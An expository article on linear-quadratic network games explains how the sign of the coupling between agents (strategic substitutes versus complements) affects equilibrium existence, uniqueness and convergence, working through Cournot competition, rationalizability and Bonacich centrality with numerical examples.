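# Strategic substitutes and complements in linear-quadratic games: how the sign of the coupling shapes equilibrium

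## Linear-quadratic games and the sign of the coupling

In game theory, actions are *strategic substitutes* if each player wants to do less when others do more, and *strategic complements* if each player wants to do more. When two firms sell the same product, their outputs are often substitutes, because one firm's expansion lowers the price and the other then wants to produce less. When two colleagues work on a joint research project, their efforts are complements, because one's effort makes the other's hours more productive.

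Linear-quadratic games are among the simplest games in which actions can be either strategic substitutes or strategic complements. *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (Golub 2026) cites applications in research on classroom peer effects, criminal networks and industrial R&D. Each agent picks one number, and its cost is quadratic in that number, so its best choice is a linear function of what the others choose (cut off at zero if actions cannot be negative). One coefficient per agent measures how strongly it reacts to the others, and the sign of that coefficient determines whether the actions are substitutes or complements. The sign also affects whether an equilibrium exists, whether it is unique, and whether the agents would reach it by adjusting to each other.

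### From one decision to a matrix

Suppose two farmers with adjoining land are each deciding how many acres of a new seed variety to sow. Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *Provision of Public Goods on Networks*, use farmers like these as an example of substitutes, because those whose neighbours are experimenting are less likely to experiment themselves. Say that the labour and risk of sowing x_1 acres amount to ½x_1² for the first farmer, and that each acre teaches her something worth a_1. On her own she minimises ½x_1² − a_1x_1, so she sows a_1 acres. If her neighbour sows x_2 acres, she can learn part of what an extra acre would have taught her by watching the neighbour's crop, so each of her own acres is worth K_1x_2 less to her. She then minimises ½x_1² + (K_1x_2 − a_1)x_1.

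With more agents, a weighted sum takes the place of the single neighbour. Agent i minimises

J_i = ½x_i² + (K_i z_i − a_i)x_i, where z_i = Σ_j G_ij x_j.

The network G is a matrix of non-negative numbers with zeros on the diagonal, where G_ij measures how much j's action affects i. The weight K_i measures how strongly i reacts. Parise and Ozdaglar (2017) write the game this way in *A variational inequality framework for network games*. Because agents minimise a cost, a positive K_i means substitutes and a negative K_i means complements. In the game that Golub describes, however, agents maximise a payoff and a positive coefficient means complements, so the sign is easy to misread when comparing papers.

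The derivative of J_i with respect to the agent's own action, its marginal cost, is x_i + K_i z_i − a_i. The cost curve is a parabola opening upwards, so the agent does best where this derivative is zero, or at zero if that point is negative. The best response is therefore

max(0, a_i − K_i z_i).

Suppose both farmers have a = 1 and K = ½, with G_12 = G_21 = 1. Each farmer's best response to x is then 1 − ½x, so if both sow 2/3 of an acre, neither wants to change. That pair is a *Nash equilibrium*, a list of actions in which every agent's action is a best response to the others'. If K is −½ instead, the best response is 1 + ½x, and both sow 2 acres in equilibrium.

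The quadratic cost is less restrictive than it looks. Naghizadeh and Liu begin with a different payoff, in which an agent's benefit is concave in the weighted total of its own and its neighbours' effort, and each unit of its own effort has a constant cost. The agent exerts only enough effort to bring the total up to a target. Its best response has exactly the form above, so any result about the equilibria of one game also holds for the other.

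Stacking the marginal costs of all agents gives F(x) = Ax − a, where A = I + KG is the *game matrix* and K is the diagonal matrix of weights. For two agents, A has rows (1, p) and (q, 1), with p = K_1G_12 and q = K_2G_21. The first agent's marginal cost rises by p when the second agent does one unit more.

### Where the two terms come from

The sign of the coupling is the sign of the cross-derivative ∂²J_i/∂x_i∂x_j = K_iG_ij. *Strategic complementarity in games* (2024) defines complements in terms of payoffs, as having a non-negative cross-derivative. A payoff is the negative of a cost, so this condition is again K_i ≤ 0.

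Jeremy Bulow, John Geanakoplos and Paul Klemperer coined the terms "strategic substitutes" and "strategic complements" in a 1985 article about firms that sell in several markets. A firm's move in one market can change its marginal costs in a second, where its rivals then adjust. Whether the adjustment helps or harms the firm depends on whether more aggressive play by the firm lowers the rivals' marginal profit (substitutes) or raises it (complements). The economists' working paper, *Multimarket Oligopoly* (1983), had already shown that competition in either quantities or prices can have either sign. For example, price competition with linear demand gives complements, and so does quantity competition when demand has constant elasticity (a price change of one per cent always shifts sales by the same percentage).

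### Reacting to others versus gaining from them

A rival's effect on a firm's *total* profit is distinct from its effect on the firm's marginal profit, which is the profit on the next unit. Economists call the effect on the total a *spillover*, which is positive if others' actions help the firm and negative if they hurt it.

The cost function above hides this difference. Differentiating it with respect to someone else's action gives ∂J_i/∂x_j = K_iG_ijx_i, so substitutes seem always to hurt and complements always to help. But the farmer plainly gains from her neighbour's trial. What the formula leaves out is the value of the lessons she gets for free, which one can add as a term −s_iz_i. This term does not contain x_i. It drops out of her marginal cost, and her best response and the matrix A stay as they were. Since s_i can be anything, either sign of coupling can go with either sign of spillover:

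- Others' effort helps, and the agent does less. The farmers are one case. Another is computer security when an agent's protection depends on the sum of its own and its neighbours' investment.
- Others' output hurts, and the agent does less. This is quantity competition with linear demand.
- Others' effort helps, and the agent does more. Golub's example is a group project whose value grows with the product of two members' efforts.
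- Others' effort hurts, and the agent does more. Naghizadeh and Liu mention an attacker who picks the least protected target. When the neighbours improve their defences, an agent becomes more exposed and has to follow.

Spillovers affect how good an equilibrium is, but its location and uniqueness depend only on K, G and a. In Golub's project with two members, a = 1 and K = −¼, each member puts in 4/3 in equilibrium. A planner maximising the members' total payoff would have each put in 2, which would raise that total by one eighth. The members put in less because neither counts the benefit to the other.

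### Tests for a single equilibrium

Parise and Ozdaglar rewrite the equilibrium condition as a *variational inequality*. If x is an equilibrium, no agent can lower its cost by a small move within its allowed range, so F_i(x)(y_i − x_i) ≥ 0 for every allowed y_i. Adding over agents gives

F(x)ᵀ(y − x) ≥ 0 for every feasible y.

The converse also holds, because choosing a y that differs from x in only one entry recovers that agent's condition. Each agent's cost is convex in its own action, so checking small moves is enough. When actions must be non-negative, the condition means that an active agent has zero marginal cost and an inactive agent has a marginal cost of zero or more.

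This form lets us study uniqueness through A. Suppose x and y are distinct equilibria, and let w = x − y. Adding agent i's conditions at x and y gives w_i(Aw)_i ≤ 0. This inequality must hold for every agent, so any property of A that makes that impossible rules out a second equilibrium.

A game is *strongly monotone* if the symmetric part (A + Aᵀ)/2 has only positive eigenvalues. The sum of the products w_i(Aw)_i is then positive for every non-zero w, which contradicts the inequality just derived. Strong monotonicity guarantees exactly one equilibrium on any closed convex action set, including when each agent divides a budget between several activities.

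A is a *P-matrix* if all its principal minors are positive. These are the determinants of the submatrices left after deleting any set of rows and the matching columns. Equivalently, for every non-zero w, at least one agent has w_i(Aw)_i > 0. In a strongly monotone game, the sum of these terms over all agents is positive for every non-zero w, so at least one term is positive and A is a P-matrix. The weaker P-matrix property still guarantees exactly one equilibrium, but it needs a simpler action set, in which each agent picks one number from an interval (which may be unbounded).

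Naghizadeh and Liu show that when actions are non-negative, the game has exactly one equilibrium for every choice of a if and only if A is a P-matrix. They illustrate this with two agents and a = 1. For p = q = ½, A is a P-matrix and the only equilibrium is the earlier one, where both agents choose 2/3. A is not a P-matrix for p = q = 2, which gives three equilibria, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1/3, 1/3), or for p = q = −2, which gives none. Substitutes never push an agent above its standalone level a_i, so actions are bounded and an equilibrium always exists. Complements impose no such bound, and when p = q = −2 each agent keeps raising its effort in response to the other's, without limit.

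In a *potential game*, one function U captures every agent's gain from changing its own action. Here, such a function requires K_iG_ij = K_jG_ji, which makes A symmetric, and it takes the form U(x) = ½xᵀAx − aᵀx. The equilibria are the stationary points of U on the action set, and there can be several. With p = q = 2, the two lopsided equilibria are minima of U and the even one is a saddle point. For a symmetric matrix, the P-matrix condition and strong monotonicity are equivalent, and either one makes U strongly convex, with a single minimum.

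The last test replaces every weight by its absolute value and checks whether I − |K|G is a P-matrix. This is the *sign-blind test*, called the P_Υ condition in the literature. If the game passes, the best response is a contraction: for any two lists of actions, the corresponding lists of best responses are closer together by at least a fixed factor, when distance is measured by the largest suitably weighted gap. A contraction has only one fixed point, so the equilibrium is again unique. Passing the test also implies that A is again a P-matrix.

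With two agents, all of this reduces to conditions on p and q.

| Property | Condition for two agents | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly monotone | −2 < p + q < 2 | One equilibrium on any closed convex set |
| P-matrix | pq < 1 | One equilibrium on intervals |
| Sign-blind test | −1 < pq < 1 | One equilibrium, and contracting best responses |
| Potential game | p = q | Equilibria are stationary points of U |

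Strong monotonicity and the sign-blind test each imply the P-matrix property, but neither implies the other. For p = 3 and q = 0.2, the product is 0.6 and the sum is 3.2, so the game passes the sign-blind test but is not monotone. For p = 2 and q = −2, the sum is zero and the product is −4, so the game is strongly monotone but fails the sign-blind test. For p = 4 and q = −1, the game meets neither condition, but its equilibrium is still unique.

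The second and third of these examples need one agent of each sign. In a two-agent game where both agents have the same sign, strong monotonicity implies the sign-blind test. A game made up only of substitutes therefore needs at least three agents to satisfy strong monotonicity but fail the test. Parise and Ozdaglar's example has ten agents.

### How agents might get there

A unique equilibrium is of little use as a prediction if agents who adjust to each other never reach it. Most of the literature studies *best-response dynamics*, which come in three versions. In the simultaneous version, all agents switch to their best response to the previous round. In the sequential version, they take turns. In the continuous version, each agent moves towards its best response at a speed equal to the remaining gap.

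*Gradient play* requires each agent to know only the slope of its own cost. The agent steps downhill from x_i to x_i − τF_i(x), stopping at zero if the step would take it below. Since x_i − F_i(x) equals a_i − K_iz_i, a gradient step of size τ = 1 is a simultaneous best response. With very small steps, and away from the boundary, gradient play becomes the continuous version of best-response play.

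In the two-farmer example, the sign of K determines whether simultaneous best responses overshoot the equilibrium. With K = ½ and both farmers starting from zero, each moves to 1, then ½, ¾ and 5/8, alternating above and below the equilibrium of 2/3 and getting closer each time. With K = −½, each rises through 1, 1½ and 1¾ towards the equilibrium of 2 without overshooting it.

Parise and Ozdaglar set out which conditions guarantee convergence when agents adjust continuously, one at a time, or simultaneously. The sign-blind test guarantees it in all three cases. A strongly convex potential U guarantees it for continuous and sequential adjustment, because every move lowers U. Simultaneous adjustment can still fail to converge, because each agent corrects for the same gap without allowing for the others' corrections. In one of their examples, four agents whose actions are substitutes, each affecting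 all the others with weight ½, keep oscillating for this reason. Strong monotonicity without a potential guarantees convergence only for continuous adjustment and for gradient play with small enough steps.

A two-agent game illustrates that last case. Let K_1 = 2 and K_2 = −2, with a_1 = 3 and a_2 = 1, so that the first agent lowers its action when the second raises its own, while the second raises its action when the first does. The game is strongly monotone, and its only equilibrium is (0.2, 1.4). From (0, 1), however, best responses cycle through (1, 1), (1, 3) and (0, 3) before returning to (0, 1), whether the agents move simultaneously or alternately, with the first agent moving first. Continuous best response converges to the equilibrium, as does gradient play with any step below 0.4.

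### Why the sign matters

Suppose all agents have the same weight k and G is symmetric. Then A = I + kG is also symmetric, and the game has exactly one equilibrium for every a when the smallest eigenvalue of A is positive. Each eigenvalue λ of G becomes 1 + kλ in A, so the smallest eigenvalue of A comes from the lowest eigenvalue of G under substitutes (k > 0) and from the highest under complements (k < 0). Because G has no negative entries, its highest eigenvalue is also its largest in absolute value, and it belongs to a pattern in which all agents move in the same direction. Complements amplify this pattern. Substitutes amplify the pattern that belongs to the lowest eigenvalue, in which neighbours mostly move in opposite directions. With two agents, the eigenvalues of G are 1 and −1, so only the size of k matters. But three mutual neighbours cannot all move in opposite directions to one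 another. When everyone affects everyone equally, the highest eigenvalue of G is N − 1 for N agents while the lowest stays at −1, so when N is large, substitutes allow a much larger |k| than complements before uniqueness fails. The sign-blind test replaces k by |k| and therefore depends on the highest eigenvalue in both cases, so a game of substitutes can fail it and still have a single equilibrium.

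## Firms choosing output: two agents, then many

The smallest game for comparing the two signs has two agents with the same weight k, who affect each other with G_12 = G_21 = 1. The game matrix A has rows (1, k) and (k, 1). When both agents raise their actions by one unit, each agent's marginal cost rises by 1 + k. When one agent raises its action by one unit and the other lowers its action by one unit, the first agent's marginal cost rises by 1 − k and the second's falls by the same amount. The factors 1 + k and 1 − k are the eigenvalues of A. Both are positive as long as |k| is below 1, so substitutes and complements have the same threshold.

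Changing the sign of k only swaps the two eigenvalues because it is equivalent to recording the second agent's action with a minus sign, as y = −x_2. For a firm, y could be the amount by which it cuts its output. The cross term kx_1x_2 in each agent's cost becomes −kx_1y, so a game of substitutes turns into a game of complements with the same |k|. The firms behave as before, since producing less when a rival produces more is the same as producing more when the rival cuts more. *Strategic complementarity in games* traces this device to a 1990 article by the economist Xavier Vives and gives a market with two competing producers as the typical use.

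The device fails for three agents who all affect each other. Reversing one agent's action leaves the other two as substitutes. Reversing two agents' actions also leaves those two as substitutes, because the minus signs cancel.

### A floor without a ceiling

Reversing an action also reverses the limits on it, so if x_2 cannot be negative, y cannot be positive. This breaks the symmetry between positive and negative k once |k| exceeds 1. If both agents have a = 1 and actions cannot be negative, then for any k between −1 and 1 there is one equilibrium, in which both choose 1/(1 + k). This is about 0.53 for k = 0.9 and 10 for k = −0.9.

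With k above 1, an agent whose neighbour chooses 1 would like to choose 1 − k, but that is negative, so it chooses zero. The neighbour then has no reason to move away from 1. So (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both equilibria, alongside the symmetric equilibrium where each agent chooses 1/(1 + k). With k below −1, both agents would have to choose the same x, with x = 1 + |k|x, which no non-negative number satisfies. The earlier examples at k = 2 and k = −2 are therefore typical: there are three equilibria for every k above 1 and none for any k below −1. At k = 1, every pair of non-negative choices that sums to 1 is an equilibrium, while at k = −1 there is none.

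Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours (2014), in *Strategic Interaction and Networks*, give a short proof that games with strategic substitutes always have an equilibrium. Since every best response lies between 0 and a, the best responses map the box of all lists of actions in that range continuously into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, such a map sends at least one list to itself, and that list is an equilibrium. Parise and Ozdaglar use the same argument for curved best responses. It works if best responses never rise with the others' actions and every agent has a lowest allowed action, because an agent's response to everyone else's lowest actions is then the highest it would ever choose.

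Complements have no such ceiling unless the modeller adds one. With k = −2 and actions between 0 and 10, the only equilibrium has both agents at 10. Raising the cap to 20 moves the equilibrium to 20, so it reflects the cap more than the agents' incentives. If actions can range from −10 to 10, there are three equilibria: (10, 10), (−10, −10) and (−1, −1). Strong substitutes also have three. A floor at zero rules out the two negative equilibria, and removing the ceiling as well leaves none.

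### Many agents who all affect each other

Now let N agents all affect one another equally, so that every off-diagonal entry of G is 1. If all of them raise their actions by one unit, each one's marginal cost rises by 1 + k(N − 1). If instead their changes sum to zero, the others' changes sum to the negative of any one agent's own change, so that agent's marginal cost changes by 1 − k times its own change. A therefore has eigenvalue 1 + k(N − 1) with multiplicity 1 and eigenvalue 1 − k with multiplicity N − 1.

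For substitutes, only 1 − k can become negative, so there is one equilibrium for every k below 1, however many agents there are. One can also see this without eigenvalues. Let S be the sum of all actions. An active agent chooses x_i = a_i − k(S − x_i), which rearranges to

x_i = (a_i − kS)/(1 − k),

and an agent for whom this is negative chooses zero. When k is below 1, a higher S means a lower action for every active agent. The actions therefore add up to S at only one value of S. *Strategic complementarity in games* reports a more general version, in which best responses fall with the others' total and may be curved. If the slope is above −1 for every player, the equilibrium is unique for any number of players.

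For complements, the eigenvalue that can reach zero is 1 + k(N − 1), so |k| has to stay below 1/(N − 1). With ten agents that limit is 1/9, or about 0.11, whereas for substitutes k can go up to 1. If a = 1 for everyone, each of the ten agents chooses 1/(1 + 9k), which is 10 for k = −0.1, 100 for k = −0.11, 0.53 for k = 0.1, and 0.11 for k = 0.9.

A small difference between agents has very different effects close to the two limits. Suppose ten agents have k = 0.9 and one agent's standalone level a_i rises from 1 to 1.01. In the new equilibrium that agent chooses 0.2 and the other nine choose 0.1 each, so a one per cent advantage leads it to choose twice as much as each of the others. With k = −0.1, all ten agents start at 10, and the same change raises that agent's action by 0.018 and everyone else's by 0.009. The total rises by ten times the change in a_i, but the agents remain almost equal.

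When k > 1, the game with substitutes has many equilibria. With equal a, any group of m agents can be active at 1/(1 + k(m − 1)) each while everyone else stays at zero. This gives 2^N − 1 equilibria, or 1,023 for ten agents. Bramoullé and colleagues warn that the number of equilibria can also grow exponentially with the number of agents when the agents interact on a network.

### Cournot competition

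The best-known game in which everyone affects everyone is Cournot competition, where firms sell the same good and each decides how much to produce. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Oscillations in Cournot Games with Best Response Strategies*, use the standard linear version. The price is D − Q, where Q is total output, and each unit costs firm i an amount c_i to make. The firm's profit is (D − Q − c_i)x_i, so the profit on its next unit is

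D − c_i − (the rivals' total output) − 2x_i.

One more unit from a rival lowers the firm's marginal profit by 1, because it lowers the price by 1. One more unit of the firm's own output lowers marginal profit by 2, because the price falls by 1 and the next price drop will apply to one more unit. The ratio of these effects is the weight, k = ½. Dividing the profit by 2 and changing its sign gives exactly the linear-quadratic cost, with a_i = (D − c_i)/2, the output the firm would choose as a monopolist.

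A steeper demand curve scales both effects equally, so k stays at ½. k is smaller if the products are only partial substitutes or if marginal cost rises with output. In all of these markets k is below 1, so the Cournot equilibrium is unique for any number of firms. When k = ½ and all N firms have a = 1, each produces 2/(N + 1).

It is much harder to say whether the firms would reach the equilibrium. Suppose that every firm sets its next output as a best response to its rivals' current output. If all firms produce e more than in equilibrium, each firm's rivals together produce (N − 1)e too much, and the firm responds by producing (N − 1)e/2 less than in equilibrium. One round therefore multiplies a common deviation by −(N − 1)/2. Deviations that add up to zero shrink toward zero, since each round halves them.

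| Number of firms | Equilibrium output per firm (a = 1) | Multiplier of a common deviation | Upper limit on the gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2/3 | −1/2 | 4/3 |
| 3 | 1/2 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2/5 | −3/2 | 4/5 |
| 10 | 2/11 | −9/2 | 4/11 |

Output converges to equilibrium with two firms, cycles forever with three, and overshoots by a larger amount each time with four or more. Economists usually credit this result to Theocharis, who published it in 1960. But Puu (2008), in *On the stability of Cournot equilibrium when the number of competitors increases*, points out that Palander had made the argument in 1939 and presented much of it at a conference in 1936. Palander wrote that three competitors never return to equilibrium but continue in "an endless oscillation".

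The overshooting is bounded because no firm produces less than zero and, after one round, no firm produces more than its monopoly output. For example, if four firms with a = 1 all start at 0.41, just above the equilibrium of 0.4, their outputs move to 0.385, then 0.4225, then 0.366. Each swing is 50% larger than the last until all four firms shut down in the eleventh round. From then on, every firm alternates between the monopoly output of 1 and zero.

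Liu and colleagues proved that simultaneous best responses in the linear model always end either in the equilibrium or in a two-period cycle, even if the firms have different costs. The proof uses the fact that a best response falls when rivals produce more, so applying it twice gives a response that rises. If every firm produces at least as much now as it did some even number of periods ago, the same will hold at every later interval of that length. Outputs at those intervals therefore never fall, and since they cannot exceed a fixed limit, they converge. Liu and colleagues sort the possible cycles into three kinds. In the first, every firm produces nothing in one of the two periods. In the second, only one or two firms produce in one period and more join them in the next. The third occurs with exactly three firms.

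### Moving more slowly

The oscillation depends on all firms making their full correction at the same moment. If they adjust continuously, the gap shrinks as they move, so they slow down before overshooting. Away from zero output, a common deviation decays at rate 1 + k(N − 1) and differences between firms decay at rate 1 − k. In the Cournot game these rates are (N + 1)/2 and ½. Additional firms therefore make a common deviation decay faster under continuous adjustment, but they make the swings larger when all firms correct fully at once.

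Taking turns also works, because each move lowers the potential U by at least half the square of the change in output, so the changes must become small. If the four firms start from zero and move one after another, they choose 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 in the first pass, which strongly favours the first mover. Their outputs are 0.56, 0.53, 0.39 and 0.26 after the second pass and 0.41, 0.47, 0.43 and 0.34 after the third, converging to 0.4 each.

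Firms that all move at once can also converge if each covers only part of the distance. A gradient step of size τ multiplies each deviation by 1 − τλ, where λ is the eigenvalue of A for that pattern. The result stays between −1 and 1 for all patterns if τ is below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue. With substitutes this means

τ < 2/(1 + k(N − 1)),

or 4/(N + 1) for Cournot firms. The last column of the table gives this limit. A full best response is a step of τ = 1, and the limit falls to 1 at exactly three firms, which is Theocharis's threshold again. With four firms any step below 0.8 is safe, and a step of 0.4 removes a common deviation in a single round. Fisher drew attention to the importance of adjustment speed in this model in 1961, soon after Theocharis's article.

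Parise and Ozdaglar give a four-agent example in which simultaneous best responses keep oscillating. It is the Cournot game with four firms and a = 1. The eigenvalues of A are 5/2 and ½, so the game is strongly monotone. Parise and Ozdaglar also use the example to show that strong monotonicity does not make the best response a contraction. If actions may take any value and two lists of actions differ by 1 in every entry, the best responses to them differ by 1.5 in every entry.

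The sign-blind test here requires |k|(N − 1) < 1. Substitutes can fail this test and still have a single equilibrium. But it is the right condition for simultaneous best responses to converge, because agents with equal a who fail it will cycle from some starting points.

The threshold of three firms is not a reliable forecast for real markets, partly because firms may not all follow the same rule. *On the stability of the Cournot equilibrium* (2011), a working paper from the University of Amsterdam, modifies Theocharis's model so that firms responding naively to last period's output compete with firms that play the equilibrium output, or with fully rational ones. Theocharis's threshold then appears as a special case. A mixture can make the equilibrium more stable. If only m of the N firms respond naively and the rest keep to the equilibrium output, the size of a deviation common to the m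 firms is multiplied by (m − 1)/2 each period, so the total number of firms no longer matters.

The other reason comes from Puu, who argues that Theocharis compared the wrong markets. A firm with constant marginal cost could supply any quantity, so each firm added to the market is another potentially huge producer. Economists studying the effects of increased competition usually want to compare a few large firms with many small ones. Puu built a model in which each firm has a capacity limit that shrinks as the number of firms grows, and found that the instability disappears. Puu's model has curved demand, but a linear version shows why. Suppose that marginal cost rises with output at slope d when one firm owns all the industry's plant. If N firms own equal shares of that plant, each firm's marginal cost rises N times as steeply, and the weight becomes k = 1/(2 + Nd). Simultaneous best responses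 then converge if N(1 − d) < 3. With d = 0 this is Theocharis's result, with d = ½ the firms converge if there are fewer than six of them, and with d of 1 or more they converge for any N.

### Complements: one condition for everything

With complements, if every agent is e above equilibrium, each agent's best response is also above it, by |k|(N − 1)e. This is smaller than e exactly when |k| is below 1/(N − 1), which is also the condition for a unique equilibrium. So simultaneous, sequential and continuous best responses all lead to the equilibrium whenever it is unique. With substitutes, uniqueness does not guarantee this. *The relationship between stability and uniqueness in models* credits Dastidar (2000) with showing that uniqueness in Cournot games implies local stability under gradient play, given a restriction on the sign of best responses.

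The difficulty with complements is slow convergence. Ten agents with a = 1 and k = −0.1 have an equilibrium of 10. Starting from zero, they move to 1, then 1.9, then 2.71. They reach 6.5 after ten rounds and 9 after 22. Larger steps are safe here because the largest eigenvalue of A is only 1 + |k|. The agents could move by almost 1.8 times the gap to their best responses each round and still converge. Substitutes close to their own limit also converge slowly, but in their case the differences between agents are slow to fade.

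### Reaching equilibrium by reasoning

Agents might also try to work out the equilibrium before anyone has acted. An action is *dominated* if some other action gives the agent a strictly better result whatever the others do. A rational agent never chooses a dominated action. If the agents know this about each other, they can delete all dominated actions, then delete any that become dominated in the smaller game, and so on. A game is *dominance-solvable* if only one action per agent survives. A closely related set is the *rationalizable* actions, which are best responses to some belief about what the others will do, where the actions in that belief must be justified in the same way.

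Two Cournot firms with a = 1 can find the equilibrium by ruling out outputs step by step. Neither firm would ever produce more than 1, its monopoly output. A firm that knows this about its rival has no reason to produce less than 1/2. Neither should then produce more than 3/4, and so neither should produce less than 5/8. The bounds converge to 2/3, each firm's equilibrium output.

With three firms, the same reasoning stops after one step, as Battigalli's (2023) lecture slides, *Rationalizability*, show. A firm that expects each of its two rivals to produce 1 does best to produce nothing, and a firm that expects them to produce nothing does best to produce 1, so further steps rule out no more outputs. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, had already concluded that with three or more firms every output from zero to the monopoly level is rationalizable, even though the game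 has only one equilibrium. Bernheim conceded that the extreme outputs require extreme and perhaps improbable beliefs. But a firm that holds such a belief is making no logical mistake, and knowing that all its rivals are rational would not give it a reason to abandon the belief.

Weinstein and Yildiz later reached a similar conclusion while still assuming that firms play an equilibrium. They introduced slight doubts about what firms believe about each other's beliefs. In their Cournot application, even a fixed equilibrium then implies only that no firm produces more than a monopolist would.

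Reasoning has the same threshold as simultaneous best responses. If all outputs lie between a lower and an upper bound, the best response to the upper bound becomes the new lower bound, and vice versa. Each step multiplies the gap between the bounds by k(N − 1), so they converge only if this factor is below 1. Borgers and Janssen (1995), in *On the Dominance Solvability of Large Cournot Games*, explain that for Cournot games like theirs, deleting dominated outputs leaves only the equilibrium if and only if naive best responses converge to it from every starting point. *A fixed point characterization of the dominancesolvability of lattice games* (2007) gives a test for games with strategic substitutes in general. Such a game is dominance-solvable if and only if the best response applied twice has a single fixed point. Three or more identical Cournot firms fail this test because their best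 responses alternate between all producing zero and all producing 1.

Complements do not have this problem. In *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, Milgrom and Roberts (1990) proved that the actions surviving repeated deletion have a smallest and a largest element, and that both are equilibria. This is because the best response to a lower bound is again a lower bound. Repeating this step raises the lower bound to the smallest equilibrium, and the upper bound falls to the largest in the same way. If there is only one equilibrium, the two bounds meet there, whatever the number of agents. Milgrom and Roberts also showed that a wide class of learning processes, including best responses and Bayesian learning, ends up within the same bounds. One of their applications is price competition with linear demand, which has a single equilibrium.

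Their theorem assumes that actions have an upper limit, which matters in the linear-quadratic game. Suppose the ten agents with k = −0.1 can choose actions from 0 to 20. One round of deletion leaves the range from 1 to 19, the next leaves 1.9 to 18.1, and eventually only 10 remains. Without an upper limit, the lower bound still rises to 10, but every action above 10 survives because an agent can justify it by expecting the others to do even more. The theorem also rules out little when equilibria are far apart. In the two-agent game with k = −2 and actions between −10 and 10, the smallest and largest allowed actions are both part of an equilibrium, so agents cannot rule out any action.

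Like Puu, Borgers and Janssen object to a feature of the standard comparison, but they change the demand side. In Bernheim's Cournot market, the number of firms grows while the number of consumers stays fixed. Borgers and Janssen let both grow together. If the price is D − Q/N and each firm's marginal cost rises with slope d, the weight is again 1/(2 + Nd), so firms can deduce the equilibrium when N(1 − d) < 3. This condition holds in a market of any size if d is at least 1, but fails once the market is large enough if d is below 1.

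Borgers and Janssen connect this with the cobweb model, in which producers supply whatever is profitable at last period's price. In the linear example, each period of the cobweb multiplies a deviation by −1/d, so the process converges when d is above 1. They show more generally that, apart from borderline cases, a sufficiently large Cournot market of this kind is dominance-solvable if and only if the cobweb process converges from every starting price.

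## Complements on a network

Friends often raise one another's effort. A student gets more from an hour of study when her study partners have prepared too, crime comes more easily to someone whose friends commit it, and a messaging system is worth more to a person whose contacts use it. In the linear-quadratic game, K_i is negative in all three cases. Suppose every agent has the same weight, K_i = −c with c > 0. Agent i's best response is then a_i + cz_i. Unless stated otherwise, every a_i below is positive, so the floor at zero never binds and an equilibrium is a non-negative solution of

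x = a + cGx.

When everyone affects everyone equally, agents' efforts differ only because their values of a differ. On a network, an agent's effort also depends on who its neighbors are and who their neighbors are.

### Effort as a sum over walks

Suppose three students sit in a row and each studies with whoever sits next to them. Let a = 1 and c = ½, and let each link have weight 1. In equilibrium, the middle student puts in 4 units of effort and the two at the ends put in 3 each. If all three start from zero and adjust their effort at the same time in each round, they first choose 1 each. Over the next three rounds, the middle student moves to 2, 2.5 and 3, and the end students move to 1.5, 2 and 2.25.

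Each round adds one term to a series. Substituting x = a + cGx into its own right-hand side again and again gives

x = a + cGa + c²G²a + c³G³a + … = (I − cG)⁻¹a.

The entry of Gᵗ in row i and column j adds up the *walks* of t links from i to j, where a walk may use the same link more than once. The middle student has two walks of one link, two walks of two links (to either neighbour and back) and four walks of three links. Her effort is therefore 1 + 2(½) + 2(¼) + 4(⅛) + … = 4. The walks that return to her count because her effort encourages her neighbours, whose extra effort encourages her in turn.

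Sociologists used this sum before economists derived it from a game. *Bonacich centrality* measures a person's position in a network by counting all walks from that person, with a walk of t links weighted by cᵗ. Phillip Bonacich proposed it in 1987, building on a 1953 index by Leo Katz. Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006), in *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted: The Key Player*, proved that equilibrium efforts are proportional to it. When a = 1 for everyone, effort and centrality are equal. When the a_i differ, each walk is also weighted by the a_j of the agent where it ends.

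If G is symmetric, the formula also acts as a filter. Any pattern in a that is an eigenvector of G, with eigenvalue λ, appears in x multiplied by 1/(1 − cλ). Complements therefore amplify patterns in which friends are similar and shrink patterns in which they differ. *Learning Quadratic Games on Networks* (Leng, Dong and colleagues, 2020) makes this point and uses the formula in reverse to infer a hidden network from the actions people take in several games. The inference is difficult when c is close to zero, because actions then barely depend on the network.

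### Who matters most

Ballester and colleagues also asked which person a planner should remove to reduce total effort the most, as police might want to do with a criminal network. Their example has eleven people. Ten are split into two groups of five, and all the members of a group are friends with each other. The eleventh, the bridge, is friends with two members of each group. With a = 1, efforts and the effects of removing someone are as follows.

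| Person | Effort, c = 0.1 | Fall in total if removed, c = 0.1 | Effort, c = 0.2 | Fall in total if removed, c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge | 1.75 | 2.92 | 8.33 | 41.67 |
| A friend of the bridge | 1.88 | 3.28 | 9.17 | 40.33 |
| Anyone else | 1.72 | 2.79 | 7.78 | 32.67 |

The bridge's neighbors have the most links and exert the most effort at both values of c. At c = 0.1, removing one of them also reduces total effort the most. At c = 0.2, removing the bridge has the largest effect, because long walks count for more and many of them pass through it. Without the bridge, the two groups separate, each remaining player exerts effort 5, and total effort falls from 91.67 to 50.

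Removing a person lowers the total by b_i²/m_ii, where b_i is the person's centrality and m_ii is the discounted number of walks from that person back to themselves. When two people are to be removed, choosing the best person and then the best of those who remain may not give the largest fall. At c = 0.2, this method removes the bridge and then one of its friends, which leaves a total of 35, while removing one friend of the bridge from each group leaves 24.4.

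The full model in Ballester and colleagues also contains a *global substitutes* term: everyone's effort lowers everyone's incentive a little, whether or not they are friends. In the crime example, a friend's activity makes crime cheaper, but a high overall crime rate may make it more costly. If γ is the strength of this effect and X is total effort, equilibrium efforts satisfy

x_i = a − γX + cz_i.

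Every agent's standalone level falls by the same amount, γX, so efforts stay proportional to centrality. If B is the sum of all centralities, x_i = ab_i/(1 + γB). For the three students in a row, B is 10, so γ = 0.1 halves every effort, to 2 in the middle and 1.5 at the ends. No one drops out, because that would require γX to be at least a, but then everyone would drop out and X would be zero, a contradiction.

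This form can include games in which some pairs of agents are substitutes on balance, because G measures only how much more complementary each pair is than the least complementary pair. The limit on c does not involve γ.

### The spectral radius

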